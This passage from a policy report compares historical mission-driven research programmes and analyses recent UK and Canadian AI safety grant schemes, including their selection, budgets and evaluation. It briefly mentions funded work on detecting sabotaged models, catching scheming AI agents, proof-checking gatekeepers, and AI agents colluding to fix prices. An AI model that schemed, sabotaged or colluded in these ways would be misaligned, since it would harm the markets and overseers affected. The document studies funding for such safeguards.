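The agency's malaria programme shows that the lasting result of research can differ from the one that meets its immediate goal. Researchers tested over 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. One of these, chloroquine, came too late for the war. The army used another drug, atabrine, once researchers had established that it was safe and effective, and malaria among the troops had fallen sharply by 1944. Somebody judging the programme in 1945 might have regarded the work on chloroquine as wasted, but the drug later became one of the most important malaria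 treatments in the world.

Gross and Sampat don't think the OSRD's methods would work everywhere. NBER's *Crisis Innovation* describes the wartime military as an "anchor customer", and few civilian problems have one. In *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects* (Gross and Sampat, 2023), they say that scattered customers, divided politics and dependence on private companies would make the model harder to apply to climate change or a pandemic. They do think that the American government's response to Covid-19, despite a successful vaccine programme, lacked an agency to decide which other questions needed research and to sort good studies from bad among the many new papers. AI safety has a similar gap, with hundreds of papers a year on interpretability alone and nobody responsible for telling developers which results hold up.

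### The space race

NASA had far more money than the OSRD. Its 1966 budget was about $51 billion in 2021 dollars, or 4.4% of federal spending, and at the peak over 400,000 people worked for the agency or its contractors. Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, found that this effort had only modest effects on manufacturing, although politicians often cite Apollo as proof that a great national mission makes the whole economy more inventive.

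NASA was in a hurry, so it hired companies that were already good at the relevant technology. Those companies might have grown quickly anyway, and a simple comparison would have credited NASA with their growth. Kantor and Whalley dealt with this problem in three steps:

1. They used declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme to list the technologies that a country needed to get into space. NASA's own list might have reflected what American companies were already selling.
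2. They searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries, in which counties, had been working on those technologies before the race began.
3. They followed manufacturing in large urban counties from 1947 to 1992, and compared the industries that had a head start in space technology with those that didn't.

The industries with a head start grew by 35% to 50%, according to Kantor in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025). But other industries in the same county didn't benefit, and neither did neighbouring counties. The companies that expanded hired more people and bought more equipment without becoming much more productive. The effects were no larger in the late 1980s than in the 1960s.

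Each dollar of NASA spending raised local output by about $0.30. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, compares this with $0.60 to $0.80 for government spending in general. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain, since Kantor and Whalley's (2023) draft of *Moonshot* put it at $1.60. Both versions nevertheless suggest that Apollo did no more for growth than ordinary public spending would have.

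The study covers only manufacturing and only NASA's contractors. It leaves out the agency's own laboratories, foreign companies that picked up American ideas, and universities. Universities accounted for 1.7% of NASA-related employment in 1965, but ideas may spread more easily from a university than from a company making rocket parts.

Kantor's explanation is that the space race combined existing ideas and developed them faster, without adding much new knowledge. Money for basic science might have had wider benefits. The OSRD's work covered dozens of fields, several of them very new, which may be partly why Gross and Sampat found larger effects. The two studies also measure different outcomes, patents and factory productivity, and a county can produce many more patents without its factories becoming more productive.

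Neither study counts against funding AI safety, because nobody funds it to raise factory output. Whalley says the public should judge a mission by how much people value its completion. Apollo put people on the Moon and brought them home, but supporters of AI safety can't point to an equivalent event.

### How the ARPA model works

Governments that want the results of a mission-driven programme without creating an agency like NASA often copy DARPA, which was founded as ARPA in 1958. DARPA works differently from an ordinary grant agency at almost every stage.

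1. The agency hires a programme manager from a university, company or laboratory, usually for three to five years. Managers have little time to build a career there, so they have a reason to take risks.
2. The manager looks for a technical goal that seems very hard but possible, and argues for it to the agency's leaders. DARPA still uses a list of questions from the 1970s for this, including who will care if the work succeeds and how anyone will measure progress halfway through.
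3. The manager invites proposals and chooses the teams. Outside experts give advice, but the manager can pick a project they disliked if it adds something the other projects lack.
4. Each team's contract sets milestones. The manager visits the teams, introduces them to each other and to possible users, and changes their tasks as results come in.
5. If a team misses its milestones or another approach overtakes it, the manager can stop its funding early and give the money to somebody else. The whole programme closes after a few years.

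In "Funding Breakthrough Research" (2019), Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney expect the ARPA model to work under three conditions. First, the agency needs a mission, so that managers know what counts as success. Second, the technology should be at an early stage. Many technologies improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach their limits. An ARPA manager can make the most difference in the first slow period, when an approach looks promising but is still too uncertain for most investors. Third, something should be preventing good ideas from reaching users, such as a lack of contact between researchers in different fields. If companies are already developing the ideas well, the agency has little to add.

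The evidence that DARPA's model works is weaker than the agency's reputation implies. People remember successes like the internet more than the programmes that failed, and DARPA didn't choose its projects in a way that allows a fair comparison. ARPA-E, an energy agency based on DARPA, has kept better records. Goldstein and Kearney found that its managers used their freedom to choose projects and tended to favour proposals that divided the reviewers. In a 2020 study, Goldstein and colleagues compared start-ups that won early ARPA-E awards with rejected applicants and other clean energy companies. The winners produced more patents but had no clear advantage as businesses, which fits the warning from Mowery and colleagues that energy research also needs buyers.

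AI safety meets the conditions about as well as clean energy does. Much of the research is at an early stage, and some ideas have trouble reaching users because developers keep their best models private. The mission is less definite, and managers can't stop failing projects early unless they can tell which ones are failing. DARPA's own Explainable AI programme dropped its common tests, so its managers had no ranking of the techniques to guide them.

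In a small field, a manager who stops a project early to save money might also lose the researcher, though that risk is smaller now that AI safety has more funders.

### The ethics programme of the Human Genome Project

Unlike Apollo's managers, who wanted to build something, AI safety funders mostly want to understand and reduce the risks of what other people are building. The Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 to read the entire human genetic code, is an early example of a government paying for a project and for work on its risks at the same time.

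James Watson, the first director of the Human Genome Project at the NIH, announced that part of the budget would go to studying the project's ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). The NIH at first reserved 3% of its genome budget for ELSI research and then raised the share to 5%, which Congress made a legal minimum in 1993. The Department of Energy, the other main American funder, set aside about 3%.

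Ethics research received a fixed share of the genome budget, which protected it in a way few AI safety grants can match. Its funding grew with the genome budget, and nobody had to argue for it again each year. By the early 2010s, the NIH's ethics budget was roughly $18 million a year. Lawyers, philosophers and social scientists could build careers on questions such as whether parents should be able to test a child for a disease that appears only in middle age.

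Official reviewers were less happy about its influence. In 1992 a House of Representatives committee criticised the programme for having no clear way to turn its research into policy. Its working group was supposed to advise on policy as well as guide research, but it had no authority to make rules and little independence from the agencies running the genome project. An outside evaluation in 1996 recommended giving the two jobs to separate bodies, and the agencies dissolved the working group the following year.

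The ELSI programme did have some effect on the law. In 1995 its working group and a breast cancer coalition recommended barring health insurers from using genetic information against people. Thirteen years later, in 2008, Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which applies to health insurers and employers but not to life insurance. The ELSI researchers can reasonably claim to have supplied some of the evidence and proposals, but many patient groups and politicians had also campaigned for the law, and Congress might have acted without the researchers.

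ELSI research has lasted much longer than the Human Genome Project, which finished in 2003. The NIH still funds it, and the field has its own centres, conferences and training. That is an impressive record for field-building, but it doesn't show that the field can outlast its funding. The reserved share of funding never ended, so nobody knows how many of the researchers would have stayed without it.

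Governments couldn't easily copy the fixed share for AI. The NIH could take 5% because it was paying for the genome project itself, but private investors and customers pay for most frontier AI, so there is no comparable public budget. If Anthropic had set aside 5% of what it spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, the fund would have received about $447 million in six months, more than all philanthropic safety funders gave in most earlier years. A government would need a tax or a licence condition to require this, and developers would presumably try to count their existing safety work towards it.

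### Safety research in the National Nanotechnology Initiative

The US government argued about what to count when it funded research on the risks of nanotechnology. The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) started in 2001 to coordinate federal spending on materials and devices a few billionths of a metre in size. Particles this small can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance, and some toxicologists worried that workers might inhale them. Several agencies therefore paid for research on environmental, health and safety risks.

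For 2006, the National Nanotechnology Initiative reported $37.7 million of research on the risks of nanotechnology, about 3% of a total of roughly $1.3 billion. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, checked the list of projects in 2008 and found that 22 of the 119 were not mainly about those risks. Many of the 22 were about using nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect other hazards.

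Andrew Maynard of the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group in Washington, used a stricter definition. He counted only about $13 million of highly relevant risk research for 2006, or 1% of the nanotechnology budget. An agency could honestly describe a sensor for toxic chemicals as safety research, just as the British government's package on AI security includes money for using AI against other dangers. But Congress couldn't tell how much was being spent on studying the risks until somebody outside the programme read the project descriptions one by one.

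The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the NNI's safety strategy in the same year. The strategy was mostly a list of the agencies' existing projects. The council thought it gave a useful overview of that work but lacked clear goals and any plan for reaching them. A second review, in 2012, recommended separating responsibility for studying nanotechnology's risks, including control of the budget, from responsibility for promoting the technology.

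Spending on research into the risks of nanomaterials grew to around $100 million a year in the early 2010s, and some of the results are in practical use. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommended limits on workers' exposure to very fine titanium dioxide in 2011 and to carbon nanotubes in 2013. NIST produced standard samples of nanoparticles so that laboratories could check their measurements against the same material. University centres trained toxicologists to work with these substances.

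The research again had little influence on binding rules. The exposure limits are recommendations, and employers don't break the law merely by exceeding them. This may be partly because many early fears about nanotechnology turned out to be exaggerated, so regulators had less reason to act. Still, the research that was used directly was the kind that gave employers a number to measure exposure against.

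The genome and nanotechnology programmes had different weaknesses. ELSI had secure funding, but its researchers chose broad questions and no official was obliged to use their answers. The nanotechnology agencies had more obvious users for their research, but they were slow to agree on goals or on which projects to include. Both programmes also depended on agencies that wanted the underlying technology to succeed. Safety teams at AI companies have the same conflict of interest, which is another reason to fund evaluators such as METR separately.

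### Which conditions hold for AI safety

Four conditions seem to have made targeted funding more likely to succeed. No programme in the table had all of them permanently, and the comparisons are rough.

| Programme | Clear goal | Committed buyer | Stable money | Measurable progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime research | Weapons and medicines for this war | The armed forces | Until the war ended | Results in the field |
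| Apollo | A person on the Moon and safely back | NASA | Until the landings | Test flights |
| American energy research | Several, often changing | Mostly private companies | No | Cost and reliability |
| Genome ethics | Broad | None | Yes, a fixed share | Hard to define |
| Nanotechnology safety | Unclear at first | Regulators and employers, in part | Annual budgets | Toxicity and exposure |

Some parts of AI safety have a clear goal, such as finding sabotaged models or measuring whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon, but the field as a whole doesn't, because researchers can't agree on a definition of safety. For that reason, longer grants to several competing groups would suit the more theoretical work better than strict milestones. Resolution's founders, for example, don't know which approach to alignment will work, so strict milestones could push its staff towards problems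 they already know how to solve.

Progress in AI safety is harder to measure than whether a rocket reaches orbit, because a model that passes every safety test might still behave dangerously in a situation nobody tried. Most existing measurements, such as METR's time horizon, are of capabilities. They can warn people of a coming danger, but they don't show that anyone has reduced it. TrojAI's sealed tests came closest to a good measure of safety, though they could still make a detector look better than it was.

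AI safety has some committed buyers for testing tools. The Pentagon's AI office has kept paying for software that checks image-recognition models, and the UK's AI Security Institute needs tests for new chatbots. Frontier developers are less dependable because they have used outside evaluators voluntarily, on terms they negotiated themselves, and could stop. Methods that make a model safer but slower or more expensive may have no committed buyer unless a government requires developers to use them.

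A government body that commissions research also has to know what to ask for. In 1971 the British government gave its health department much of the Medical Research Council's budget, so that officials could commission the research they needed. According to Mowery and colleagues, the department lacked the expertise to commission it well, and the government abandoned the arrangement for medical research in 1981. An AI regulator with money but few technical staff could easily repeat the mistake. The AI Security Institute is better prepared, although it has recently lost some of its most experienced researchers.

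AI safety funding has grown quickly but may not be stable. US government spending on energy research passed $10 billion a year around 1980 but had fallen below $4 billion by the late 1990s, in 1992 dollars. Spending rose and fell with the price of oil, and Mowery and colleagues think these swings discouraged companies from investing as well. AI safety funding could swing with share prices in a similar way, because the OpenAI Foundation and many potential donors hold much of their wealth in AI companies. Grantees of the FTX Future Fund have already lost a large donor suddenly.

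British medical research coped better partly because it had several independent sources of money, including two large charities, the health service and the pharmaceutical industry. Governments occasionally tried to coordinate or merge the public funders but mostly failed. Mowery and colleagues consider this an advantage because each funder could follow its own strategy. British agricultural research had no comparable charity and much less support from industry, and it produced fewer major advances. AI safety has more funders than it did in 2015, but Coefficient Giving still expects to provide over half of the field's philanthropic money for 2026. If it stopped funding an area of research, the other donors probably couldn't replace its grants within a year.

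## How newer government programmes are built, and what they can show

Britain has started several grant programmes for AI safety since 2024. The AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project and the Systemic AI Safety Grants, and the research agency ARIA runs Safeguarded AI. Most of the projects are still under way or have only just ended, so there is little evidence yet about what will last. But the programmes' rules already affect who can apply, how long projects can run, and how easily anyone can judge the work afterwards.

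### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Its first partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft and others had joined by February 2026, when AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants and a new total of £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

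AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so at most 7.5% of all applications succeeded, compared with 59% of those on the shortlist. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. Applicants sent a short expression of interest with a rough budget. AISI's own researchers judged each one on relevance, feasibility, innovation, capacity and "actionability", meaning whether the results would be clear and useful in practice. A proposal had to pass on all five.
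2. Each shortlisted applicant worked with one of these researchers, called a research sponsor, for about three weeks to improve the plan and budget.
3. A panel that excluded the sponsors reviewed the full applications, and a selection board made the final decision.

Sponsors could not sit on the panel, so they could not vote for proposals they had helped to write. But AISI's staff had already chosen which eighth of the applications the panel would see. The staff had only eight days between the first deadline and the results, so they may not have had long to think about an unfamiliar idea.

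The average grant is easy to calculate:

£27,000,000 ÷ 60 = £450,000

The true average may be lower. A minister told Parliament in March 2026 that the funders were distributing "up to" £27 million, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). DIGIT reported at the launch that support would include up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. If those credits are part of the £27 million, the average in cash is about £367,000.

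AISI recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months. Its grants can pay a doctoral student for work on the project, but they don't cover training or a full four-year PhD. AISI also wanted most projects to start within about two weeks of signing the agreement, although it would allow time for recruitment. These rules favour researchers who already have a team, and they make the programme better suited to producing findings than to building the field.

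Some of the winners work in fields that earlier safety funders rarely supported. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. They will use the same mathematics to study AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

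A third project shows how hard it can be to recognise relabelling. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford will test a method of training neural networks that Silverstein had already helped develop. With most training methods, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a network will reach, but with this one the solutions should follow a known probability distribution. The researchers will examine whether the method makes training faster and models better, which would interest any AI company, and whether it can steer training towards better-aligned models. An evaluator should check how much of the money went to the alignment work, because the work on speed and performance could have attracted other funding.

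In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute expected to open a second round of grants that summer. By August it thought a similar programme was unlikely that year. Grantees with six-month projects may therefore have finished with no second round to apply to. The longest projects from the first round could run into 2028, so even a good set of early papers would be weak evidence about the programme as a whole.

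### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

AISI's first grant programme focused more on the places where people use AI, such as hospitals, banks and courts, than on the models themselves. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports over 300 applications for 20 seed grants of up to £200,000, each for 12 months, so fewer than 7% of applications succeeded.

Outsiders had more influence over this selection than over the Alignment Project's. Two parts of UKRI managed the process, and more than 150 external reviewers cut the list to 82. Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, chaired the expert panel that assessed those 82, and AISI made the final choice.

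The 20 projects vary widely. One team at the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, is studying AI in hazardous industries. Other teams are training union members to recognise AI risks, testing agents that operate computers, and looking for ways to stop AI systems from working out where somebody took a photograph. ETO's definition would probably exclude the photograph project as privacy research. Some of these small grants have a better chance of a lasting effect than their size suggests, because a regulator or a union could use its own results without waiting for a frontier developer to adopt them.

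The first phase was worth £4 million of the programme's £8.5 million, and *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* promised the rest for further phases. AISI doesn't appear to have announced a call or any awards for a second phase, so one probably never opened. In August 2025 it was encouraging unsuccessful first-phase applicants to try the Alignment Project. AISI may have spent the remaining £4.5 million on other grants, which would have kept the money in the field without giving the first 20 teams a way to continue.

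### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is much more ambitious. Its budget is £59 million, according to its web page. It aims to provide mathematical guarantees that software, machines and decisions produced with AI will behave as intended.

To get such a guarantee for an AI system that runs a power grid, a team would first write a mathematical model of the grid. It would then define acceptable behaviour, for example by requiring that the system not raise the chance of a blackout by more than one in a million compared with doing nothing. The AI would have to supply a certificate, a mathematical argument that its decisions meet this condition, and a small trusted program would check it.

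Checking a certificate can be far easier than finding one. Suppose a controller halves the error in a grid's voltage at every step. The square of the error then falls by three quarters each time, so the voltage must settle. A steadily falling quantity like this, called a Lyapunov function, is a certificate of stability. Nobody could write one by hand for a large grid controlled by a neural network, but researchers may be able to train another network to find one.

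The guarantee is only as good as the model and the definition of acceptable behaviour. If the model leaves out the possibility that a storm can bring down two power lines at once, a correct certificate won't prevent that blackout. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann accepts that these assumptions will need the most careful human checking as AI takes over more of the proofs. Part of the programme therefore aims to help people write and inspect them.

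#### What ARIA changed

The original plan had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning to train AI systems to use those tools, and applications. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed and moved its £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, to the mathematical tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that leading models had improved faster than he expected and that he now thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities "by default". He had already told colleagues that he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants.

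In effect, ARIA decided that most of this money would have paid for work AI companies were about to do anyway. Funders rarely act on such a judgement so quickly and explain it in public. Among those who lost out were applicants who had spent weeks on proposals for the cancelled call.

ARIA then made cybersecurity the priority and dropped a planned second call for applications in areas such as energy and supply chains, though it let the first-phase projects finish. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds defences, and a proposal deadline of 31 October 2026. The programme is due to end in December 2027, so those teams would have little more than a year.

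The programme's purpose has also changed. Dalrymple had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checked its proofs. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement is less likely, so she wants to make society more resilient instead. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, which could protect a water system from human hackers as well as from AI. Such a firewall would be valuable, but computer intrusion long predates AI, and ETO's definition excludes research that merely uses AI against it.

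Nora Ammann took over from Dalrymple in spring 2026, when he became an adviser after almost three years as director. According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), directors typically serve three years, with a possible two-year extension, much like DARPA's programme managers. Ammann had helped run the programme from the beginning, so ARIA probably lost much less knowledge than AISI did when Irving left.

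Some evidence suggests that the basic approach can work. In HACMS, a DARPA programme that ended about a decade ago, formally verified software held up under sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But larger systems took far more effort to verify, and ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of that work.

Dalrymple expects frontier developers to use ARIA's open-source tools and examples as training tasks for new models. Adoption could then come quickly, though public money would also help companies make their models better at mathematics and programming. Ammann is still trying to work out who will maintain the tools after 2027, and they don't yet have a buyer like the one that kept Kitware's toolkit going.

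### Canada, multi-agent safety and the extra £120 million

Canada has put some of its research money through the Alignment Project. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reports that two of its researchers, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, are among four Canadian grantees. Their money comes from the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme at CIFAR, a research organisation. Adding this programme's grants to the Alignment Project's could therefore count the same projects twice. The C$50 million that Canada announced in 2024 was for the whole institute, so it is a poor guide to what outside researchers will receive.

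A $10 million fund for multi-agent safety started in June 2026. It supports research on what happens when separate AI systems trade, negotiate or compete with each other. Together, such systems could crash a market or learn to fix prices, even if each one passes its own safety tests. AISI had already funded a few small projects on this through the Systemic grants, including one at Leeds on agents that manage telephone networks. It is too soon to judge the new fund by its results.

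The largest new sum is the extra £120 million for AISI, more than four times the Alignment Project's £27 million. It is part of a package worth around £600 million, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). HM Treasury doesn't say that any of the £120 million is for grants. AISI might use some of it to support outside researchers, but current grantees can't count on that.

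### The designs compared

The table compares the three British programmes with the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants and the NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The average in the first row is $6.7 million of recommended grants divided by 37.

| Programme | Success rate | Average grant | Length | Company co-funding | Follow-on money | Published evaluation plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
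| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | About 12% | $181,000 | Up to 3 years | None known | Later rounds | Open Philanthropy promised a follow-up and published one |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Unclear | Just under $1 million | Usually 3 or 4 years | None known, but a foundation contributed | No obvious successor | None apparent |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Under 7% | Up to £200,000 | 1 year | None known | Promised, but apparently no second phase | None apparent |
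| Alignment Project | At most 7.5% | About £450,000 | 6 to 24 months | At least £5.6 million | Second round unlikely in 2026 | A final report from each project |
| Safeguarded AI | Varies by call | £2.5–3.5 million in the latest call | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 | None known | Undecided | Stated goals, but no outside evaluation apparent |

An average Alignment Project grant spread over two years is worth £225,000 a year, while many of the 2015 projects had about $60,000 a year. The newer grants are more likely to change what a team works on, at least while the funding lasts.

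AISI's grants are also short. A year is enough to test an idea and write a paper, but a university can't easily hire a good researcher for 12 months or expect one to change fields for a grant that short. The NSF's longer grants are better for keeping people, while AISI's make it easier to abandon a subject when the technology changes, as IARPA did halfway through TrojAI. A funder can get some of both advantages by promising a second grant to the best projects, and AISI seems to have intended something like this with the Systemic grants before it moved to a different programme.

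### Company money

The British government has accepted an offer from OpenAI and Anthropic of up to £200 million in credits for using their models at the new AI Biosecurity Lab. This is far more than OpenAI's £5.6 million and up to twice the £100 million of public money for the lab. Credits cost a company less to provide than their stated value, and they may leave the lab reliant on these two companies' models.

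Results from the finished programmes lasted best when somebody had a use for them, which is a reason to involve companies. Developers know which problems come up when they train and release a model, and they can provide more computing power than most universities can afford. A company that has helped to pay for a method may also be more willing to try it. But AISI's list of what grantees receive covers computing and advice from its own experts, not access to developers' unreleased models, so any closer contact depends on whether companies choose to offer it.

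OpenAI's contribution would pay for about 12 average grants (£5.6 million ÷ £450,000). The field gained those 12 projects if the money came on top of what OpenAI was already spending, but total funding did not rise if OpenAI took it from its own alignment research. Even then the public may benefit, because a university is more likely than a company to publish an unwelcome result.

OpenAI helps to fund AISI's grants while AISI tests OpenAI's models, and critics of company money can object to this. The amount is too small to give OpenAI much power over an institute about to receive another £120 million. AISI depends more on access to companies' models, which the companies could threaten to withdraw whether or not they had given it money.

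Funders' influence over which research is chosen is a more serious concern. AISI's rules allow some funders to score applications by their own methods as well as the five criteria. Restrictions on publication vary with the funder and the project. A company could therefore steer money away from research that might embarrass it without rejecting a result in public. There's no evidence that OpenAI did so. AISI was due to tell applicants its decisions in November 2025, three months before it announced OpenAI as a partner, so OpenAI may have had little say in the first round.

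Safety groups differ on whether to accept money from AI companies. METR refuses it. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo Research among 11 recipients sharing more than $5 million, though Apollo's grant is for building tools to catch scheming by AI agents, not for judging a particular company's model.

Company funding seems acceptable for theoretical work such as Bergemann and Morris's, which doesn't test any funder's product. Public or philanthropic funding is much better for research that could show a model to be unsafe. In both cases, readers need to know who paid for the research and whether the funder could have delayed publication.

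### Demand is not a result

AISI has said that the scale and breadth of the applications make it optimistic about the field. The applications are good evidence that researchers want this money. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute attracted about 300 applications, and ten years later AISI attracted more than 800. But interest in AI generally had grown enormously by then, and some of the new applicants may have been looking for new funding for existing work.

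Application counts also depend on the rules. The Alignment Project's first form was short, and one researcher could submit several different proposals. The same people may also appear in two totals, because AISI pointed rejected applicants from its earlier schemes towards this one. The applications came from 42 countries, but the winning projects came from only 8, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

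A low success rate also uses up researchers' time. If each of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applications took two days to write, researchers spent nearly seven working years on them. Applicants rejected at the first stage didn't receive individual feedback, so they may not have learned much from applying.

AISI seeks proposals for research that wouldn't otherwise happen through its Challenge Fund, a third scheme with grants of £50,000 to £200,000, according to AISI's *Grants*. Asking applicants doesn't settle whether their research meets that condition either, because they have an obvious reason to say it does.

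AISI could learn more from the 41 proposals that reached the Alignment Project's shortlist but didn't win. These applicants had the same help from research sponsors as the winners, so they make a fairer comparison than the other 700. In 2028 somebody could find out which of the 41 projects went ahead anyway and who paid for them. Because the groups are small, a comparison of retention would reliably detect only a difference of about 28 percentage points or more. But if 30 of the 41 had found other money, AISI would know that displacement was a serious problem.

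Safeguarded AI could get direct evidence of results sooner. ARIA's latest plans include paying teams to build and verify secure components, and a separate track for adversarial evaluation, in which other teams try to break such systems. This is closer to TrojAI's sealed tests than to a grantee's own report. The evaluation would be most convincing if the attackers had plenty of time, chose their own methods and could publish their successes. ARIA would also need to compare the verified components with ordinary ones under the same attacks, because software can survive a weak attack without being especially secure.

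The 20 Systemic projects were under way by mid-2025, so their 12 months should now be over. AISI could ask each team for its final results and then check a year later whether the intended users, such as the Health and Safety Executive or the trade unions, had changed anything because of those results. With only 20 grants, this would take one person a few weeks.
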